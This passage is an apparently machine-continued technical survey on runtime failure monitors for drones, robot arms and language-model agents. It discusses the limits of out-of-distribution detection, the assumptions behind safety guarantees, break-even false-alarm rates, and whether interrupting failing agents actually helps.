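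*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its internal representation could be used to identify dogs as foreign. The network did not need to learn how cats differ from dogs to tell cats from trucks, and its representations of the two animals overlapped heavily. A standard detector based on distance from the training images had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

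They also tested four networks trained on ImageNet. For each, they trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and foreign images, which a real detector would not have. On the harder sets, even this classifier could not separate the two cleanly. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible for any detector that uses these representations. This claim is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might do better, but a detector trained without foreign examples will probably do worse.

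Part of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the features that best separated one set of foreign images raised the distance-based detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But with one network, the features that worked best for one foreign set made detection worse on others. To choose the right features, an engineer would need to know what the harmful inputs look like, and a bound on misses depends on the same assumption.

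Shared failures also make it wrong to multiply error rates. If the vision network misses one wire in 100 and the monitor independently misses one in 100, together they miss one wire in 10,000. If they miss the same wires, the figure is one in 100, and the monitor catches none of the network's misses. A separate sensor makes shared failures less likely, but fog may impair both a camera and a laser rangefinder. The engineer therefore has to measure how often the monitor fails to raise an alarm when the network is wrong.

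### Alarms that hide the outcome

When an alarm prevents a crash, the flight records can't show that the crash would have happened. Suppose a company's drones make 1,000 flights. The monitor raises an alarm on 20 of them, and those drones land safely. Three of the other 980 crash. Nobody knows how many of the 20 would have crashed without the alarm. If all 20 would have, the monitor missed 3 of 23 harmful flights, or 13%. If none would have, it missed all 3 harmful flights, or 100%, and raised 20 false alarms. The records only show that the miss rate is between 13% and 100%.

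Recalibrating on these records can make the monitor worse. All three observed crashes have scores below the threshold, because a higher score would have led to a landing. If the company lowers the threshold to the lowest of these scores, its drones will land more often, and any crashes that still occur will have even lower scores. If it instead records the 20 landings as harmless flights, a retrained monitor may learn to ignore real warning signs.

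The aircraft study described earlier avoided this problem while it collected calibration data, because its supervisor program stepped in only after a failure. This works in simulation or with a safe backup. Otherwise, the company could ignore a few randomly chosen alarms, but few operators would do this when an alarm might mean a crash.

### Five questions about a guarantee

Sinha and colleagues argue that provable safety guarantees are virtually unattainable without restrictive assumptions. A guarantee is still useful if its reader can find the assumptions. Suppose a supplier tells the drone company that a monitor "misses at most 5% of failures". The company should ask:

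1. **Which event does the guarantee cover?** "Failure" could mean a crash, a large perception error or an unusual cost. A monitor can catch 95% of large perception errors and still miss most crashes, if the crashes have other causes.
2. **What is the probability over?** The 5% may be an average over possible calibration sets, and the supplier's own set may give a higher miss rate.
3. **What is the probability conditional on?** The company wants the chance of silence given a failure. The chance of a failure given silence can look excellent for a useless monitor. If one flight in 1,000 fails, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right about 99.9% of its silences.
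4. **What period does it cover?** A rate per image says little about a whole flight, because errors on successive images are related. Sinha and colleagues note that a car usually meets only one kind of weather on a trip, although its training data mix many kinds. A monitor that does badly in rain may therefore fail repeatedly on the same trip.
5. **Which assumption does it need?** For a bound on misses, the company should look for the assumption about harmful inputs and ask what would make it false.

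The next table answers these questions for the methods in the earlier sections.

| Method | Event | Probability over | Conditional on | Period | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost test on new runs | "OOD" when costs have not risen, or "within distribution" when they have ("unknown" is never an error) | Training environments, choice of policy, new runs | Whether the expected cost has risen | One batch of runs, with its size fixed in advance | Independent environments, costs between 0 and 1 |
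| Risk tracking with labels | False alarm | Original and new cases | Risk has not risen beyond the tolerance | Whole period of use | Bounded loss, correct labels |
| Risk tracking without labels | False alarm | Original and new cases | Large errors have not become more common beyond the tolerance | Whole period of use | The second model wrongly flags small errors no more often than before |
| Safety-certificate monitor | False alarm | Random movements of the robot | The certificate is valid | One run | The monitor reads the robot's true state |
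| Rank among predicted costs | False alarm or miss | Sampled futures | How extreme the observed cost is under the network's predictions | One road user at one time step | Independent samples, and harm defined by the network's predictions |
| Image detector with a p-value for each class | False alarm | Held-out images and the new image | The new image is familiar | One image | Exchangeable with held-out images of its class |
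| Warnings for drivers and grasping robots | Miss | Recorded failures and the new one | The new case is a failure | One case | Exchangeable with the recorded failures |
| Aircraft monitor with a fallback | No alarm by the first excessive perception error | Recorded failed runs and the new run | The new run contains such an error | One run | Independent runs, same controller and mix of environments |
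| Language-model output monitor | False alarm or miss | Recorded outputs and the new one | The output is safe, or unsafe | One output | Exchangeable with recorded outputs of the same kind |

The last three methods can limit misses of failures that people or instruments have identified, but only if new failures resemble recorded ones. The rank among predicted costs needs no recorded failures, but it bounds misses only for harm as the prediction network defines it, and the bound is weak for cases near the boundary. If the rise in cost is large enough, the cost test can limit misses without relying on either recorded failures or the network's definition of harm, but only after the robot has incurred that higher cost several times.

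## Testing whether acting on the alarms helps

A monitor can stay within a proven limit on misses and still do more harm than good. Its alarms may come too late to save a run, or the response may spoil runs that were going well. Flight records can't show whether an emergency landing helped, because they don't include what would have happened without it. In a simulator, researchers can go back to the moment of the alarm and try a different action.

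### Restarting a run from the same state

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, did this with simulated robot arms controlled by two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. The arms had 220 steps to finish each task. The method works as follows:

1. Run the robot as usual, and save the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps.
2. Restore a saved state and apply one response. Under "continue", the policy simply carries on. Under "recover", the arm first follows a fixed script in which it stops, puts down anything it is holding and draws back.
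3. Repeat this 4 to 16 times with small random disturbances to the arm's movements, and count how often the robot finishes the task in the steps that remain.
4. Do the same for the other response and for every other saved state.

The researchers made 128,340 such restarts. They checked that 3,000 restored states reproduced the original movements exactly. In another check, they found that some restarted runs had not received the same simulated sensor noise as the originals, so they corrected the software and reran those runs.

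A state is *recoverable* if at least one available response succeeds from there with a probability of at least τ. The *recoverability horizon* is the latest recoverable state in a run:

$$H=\max\Big\{t:\ \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} Q(s_t,a)\ \ge\ \tau\Big\}$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of available responses, and Q(s_t, a) is the probability of finishing the task in time if the robot uses response a in state s_t. In one failed run, with τ at 0.5, the horizon was step 48, so an alarm at step 56 would have been too late for these responses, even if it was accurate.

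OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 runs on the main set of tasks. If the robot could only continue, 14 of these failures contained a recoverable state. Adding the recovery script raised this number to 34. In the other 32, neither continuing nor running the script had an even chance of success from any saved state, so a better monitor would not have helped without a better response.

The script did not always help. The researchers also weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, and in one of these conditions, continuing without the script could rescue 50 of 51 failures, while the script could rescue only 43. A robot that fails through random slips can often succeed by trying again immediately, and running the script uses up 20 to 30 of the steps the robot has left.

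### How many false alarms a robot can afford

Suppose the response to an alarm is to stop the robot, reset the scene and start again. A failed run needs a reset anyway, so the alarm saves only the time that the robot would have wasted before the time limit. On a run that was going to succeed, the alarm costs a reset and a new attempt, which may fail. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues put these amounts into the expected-cost rule and get a break-even false positive rate of

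$$f^*=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f-t_d)}{1-c\,(T_s-t_{fa})+C_{\text{never}}}$$

Penalties are measured in resets. The values below are for OpenVLA-OFT with a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the robot's hand has hardly moved for some time.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Share of runs that fail | 13.7% |
| d | Share of failed runs in which the monitor raises an alarm | 87.9% |
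| c | Cost of one step | 0.00103 |
| T_f | Length of a failed run | 220 steps |
| t_d | Average time of the alarm in a failed run | Step 133 |
| T_s | Average length that the falsely stopped runs would have had | 116 steps |
| t_fa | Average time of a false alarm | Step 62 |
| C_never | Average cost of completing a task without the monitor, including retries | 0.297 |

An alarm on a failed run saves 87 steps, which are worth 0.09 resets. A false alarm costs 1.24 resets, nearly 14 times as much. The break-even rate is therefore only

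$$f^*=\frac{0.137}{0.863}\times\frac{0.879\times 0.09}{1.24}\approx 1.01\%$$

The researchers had set the threshold for a false positive rate of 5%, but the rate on new runs was 7.25%. About two-thirds of the alarms were correct, but with these resource requirements, acting on them would help only if more than 93% were. Acting on them increased the resources used per completed task by 0.0835 resets, or 28%. For π0.5, acting on the alarms would break even at a false positive rate of 0.45%, but the actual rate was 7.04%. With OpenVLA-OFT, even a detector that recognised every failure at step 0 would help only if its false positive rate were below about 3%.

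These figures assume that a typical successful run of 97 steps counts as a tenth of a reset. The researchers also tried values from 0.05 to 0.5 resets, and the monitor increased the total, measured in resets, every time. Extending their calculation gives a break-even point of about 1.3 resets per successful run. A real table could reach that point, because putting a block back may take less time than the task.

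All the failures in the study were also timeouts, which cause no damage. If each failure did damage equivalent to 0.6 resets, and the alarm came early enough to prevent it, the monitor would again break even. The result therefore applies when failures are harmless and resets are burdensome, and it should not discourage anyone from stopping a robot about to drop something heavy.

### Good detection scores without savings

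Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared their cost measure with five common criteria on 15 combinations of monitor and test setting. The five criteria were three versions of AUROC, one score that combines accuracy with speed, and the share of alarms that come before the recoverability horizon. A monitor passed if its 95% confidence interval lay entirely on the good side of a reference value. Monitors passed 61 of the 75 tests on the common criteria, but none of the 15 combinations did better than never intervening when judged by cost.

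The length of the runs explains part of this gap. Every failed run lasted the full 220 steps, so a monitor that only counted steps had a perfect AUROC. The monitor that looks for a lack of movement had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole runs, but only 0.637 when the researchers compared just an early part of each task.

Thresholds also carried over badly to new tasks. The researchers built their own version of SAFE, a failure predictor that reads a policy's internal activations. It ranked failures well, but with a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it raised false alarms on 26.5% of the successful test runs, which came from tasks it had not seen in training. Acting on its alarms added about half a reset per task completed by OpenVLA-OFT.

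Five of the 15 combinations did better than random alarms raised at the same rate, but so did a monitor that the researchers had deliberately inverted to give its highest anomaly scores when the hand was moving normally. The inverted monitor beat random alarms in all four settings, so random alarms are a weak baseline here. A fixed time limit was a stronger baseline. Stopping every OpenVLA-OFT run that was still going at step 168 averaged only 0.0038 more resets per task than never intervening, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

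Some monitors helped when the policy failed often. On the weakened versions of OpenVLA-OFT, the SAFE-style monitor did better than never intervening in three of six tests. The largest improvement was 0.043 resets per task, in a condition where 34% of runs failed. When failures are more frequent, a monitor can catch more of them, but each false alarm also does more harm because the new attempt is more likely to fail. In the weakest condition, 87 of 150 runs failed, and even a detector that caught every failure would do better than never intervening only if its false alarm rate stayed below about 10%.

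Responding to alarms more gently, with the recovery script instead of a reset, also helped. It cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, although no monitor clearly did better than never intervening on the two stronger policies. The researchers then chose each threshold to minimise cost instead of aiming for 5% false alarms. For five of the eight pairs of monitor and response, the resulting threshold was so high that the monitor raised no alarms on the test runs.

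The study covered only ten basic tasks, with many variations of each, and one fixed recovery script. A better recovery method might make the same alarms much more useful.

### Interrupting a language-model agent

Restarting a software agent is easy, but interrupting one can cause it to make mistakes. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model as a critic that predicts whether an agent will fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted a likely failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions.

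The researchers tested whether acting on the alarms helps on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining several facts. Undoing actions left the success rate of one agent, GLM-4.7, at 70%, while that of another, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to 38%.

Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails without the critic, r the share of those failures that turn into successes with it, and s the share of successes that turn into failures. The success rate then changes by

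$$p\,r-(1-p)\,s$$

so the critic helps only if p > s/(r + s). In a pilot with 50 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, the agent failed 89% of the time, r was about 12% and s about 56%. The critic should help if the agent fails more than 82% of the time, which it did. In the full test on 202 tasks, the best of four versions of the intervention raised the agent's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. This is weak evidence of a benefit, since it is the best of several results and the gain was close to the smallest that the test could detect.

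The two rates are also hard to interpret because they come from comparing one run with the critic to one run without it, and an agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time by chance. If an agent had a 50% chance of solving each task and the researchers ran it twice without the critic, the second run would "recover" about half the failures and "spoil" about half the successes. The change in the overall success rate is still a fair measure, but the researchers would need a second run without the critic to tell how much of r and s is due to chance.

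The researchers also interrupted a third agent, Qwen-3-8B, at random. The agent answered 57% of the HotpotQA questions correctly without interruptions, 51% with the critic and 49% with random interruptions at the same rate. Most of the damage therefore came from interrupting at all. Nearly all the harmful interruptions came in the first two steps, when the agent was about to succeed. The agent scored 53% when interruptions were allowed only after step 5, and 54% with the best threshold for the critic.

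A better response can make the same alarms more useful. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped coding agents that seemed likely to fail. They point out that a failing run may still contain useful edits. With a threshold set for 25% false alarms, restarting from scratch raised the share of solved problems from 66.6% to 66.8%, while their recovery procedure raised it to 71.8%.

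The best response can also differ between runs with the same risk of failure. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) restarted ALFWorld runs from the same point to compare letting the agent continue, having an expert take over, and ending the run. When the predicted risk was above 70%, the expert was the best choice in 46% of cases and ending the run in 48%. No threshold on predicted risk can separate these cases, even if the predictions are accurate.

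The researchers therefore trained a controller on the results of each response. They tested it on 300 new tasks, with a stronger language model in place of the expert. The controller handed over 35% of the tasks, and 45% succeeded. A rule based on the risk of failure handed over 48%, and 37% succeeded.

Their scoring gives one point for a success and subtracts one for a failure, plus small amounts for time and handovers. The new controller scored only 0.03 points per task more than giving up on every task at the start. The risk-based rule scored 0.14 points less than giving up, which comparing only the two controllers would not show.

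### Hard tasks and unlucky runs

High detection figures may mean little when most runs fail. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) mapped which kinds of action tend to follow which in an agent's work. Their monitor raises an alarm when the agent seems to be stuck in a loop. On runs of a coding agent, it caught 95.5% of failures with a precision of 85.9%. But 84.3% of all the runs failed, so an alarm on every run would have had a precision of 84.3%.

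The percentages for different thresholds give roughly these counts for the 400 test runs:

| Rule | Failing runs stopped (of 337) | Successful runs stopped (of 63) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop every run | 337 | 63 |
| Main monitor | 322 | 53 |
| Repetition score above 0.750 | 287 | 45 |
| Above 0.842 | 220 | 23 |
| Above 0.917 | 131 | 6 |
| Above 0.957 | 38 | 0 |

The main monitor would have stopped 53 of the 63 successful runs. The stricter thresholds look more useful. Lowering the threshold from 0.957 to 0.917 stops 93 more failing runs and 6 more successful ones, while lowering it from 0.842 to 0.750 stops 67 more failing runs and 22 more successful ones. Whether either step is worthwhile depends on how much computing time a solved problem is worth. Cho and colleagues only simulated the alarms, so their results can't show whether a restart or a human helper would have improved the outcome.

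A high score may also reflect a hard task instead of a run that has gone wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one task nine times and the other once. A score that depends only on the task has an AUROC of 0.9 over all 20 runs, but it can't predict which attempts at either task will fail.

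The two problems need different responses. A retry may succeed after an unlucky run, but an agent that nearly always fails a task will probably fail it again. In simulations with a fixed computing budget, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping runs early helped only if the monitor's AUROC among attempts at the same task was at least 0.84 to 0.93. Early in a run, the monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55. Allocating the budget by task difficulty worked better than only stopping runs.

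Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found much the same with seven recent models. Once they knew how hard a programming problem was and which model was working on it, information from the run itself did not measurably improve their predictions. They used fairly simple predictors, so a stronger monitor might find more.

They also warn against crediting a monitor with the effect of an extra attempt. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds independently, with a probability of 70% for model A and 60% for model B. Switching to B whenever A fails raises the share of problems solved from 70% to 88%, but giving A a second attempt raises it to 91%.

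### An evaluation procedure

An engineer can combine these methods to test a monitor before relying on it:

1. Decide what will happen after an alarm, and estimate what this costs on a harmless case and saves on a harmful one.
2. Calculate the break-even false positive rate for a detector that catches every failure immediately. If no realistic monitor could stay below it, work on the response first.
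3. Set the threshold on one group of tasks, and measure both error rates on tasks that had no part in training the monitor or setting the threshold.
4. Record when the alarms come. If the system can restart from saved states, compare these times with the recoverability horizon, and do the same for random alarms. In the OpenVLA-OFT settings, random alarms came too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures, so a similar figure for a monitor says little about its timing.
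5. Run the system with the response switched on, and compare the results with the baselines below.
6. Repeat the calculation with other plausible costs, and report the cost at which the verdict changes.

| Baseline | What a monitor shows by doing better |
|---|---|
| Never intervene | Acting on the alarms does more good than harm. |
| Random alarms at the same rate | The monitor picks better moments than chance. |
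| Intervene at a fixed time | The score is more useful than a clock. |
| The same number of attempts without a monitor | The gain does not come only from extra attempts. |
| Give up or hand over every task at the start | Letting the system try first is worthwhile. |

The most important baseline is never intervening, because the operator can do that without a monitor. The other baselines help to explain a gain or a loss. If a monitor beats random alarms but does not beat never intervening, it may need a higher threshold or a gentler response.

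Engineers can't put a real robot back into exactly the same state. If a failure during the test would do no serious harm, they can instead have the robot ignore a random half of the alarms and compare those runs with the runs in which it responded.

A small trial can reveal only large effects. If the response changes the outcome of one task in five, a comparison on 50 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall like MiniMax-M2.1's but not a gain of three points. When failures are rare, the trial may include none. The engineer can still measure the harm from false alarms and work out how many failures the monitor would have to prevent to offset it.
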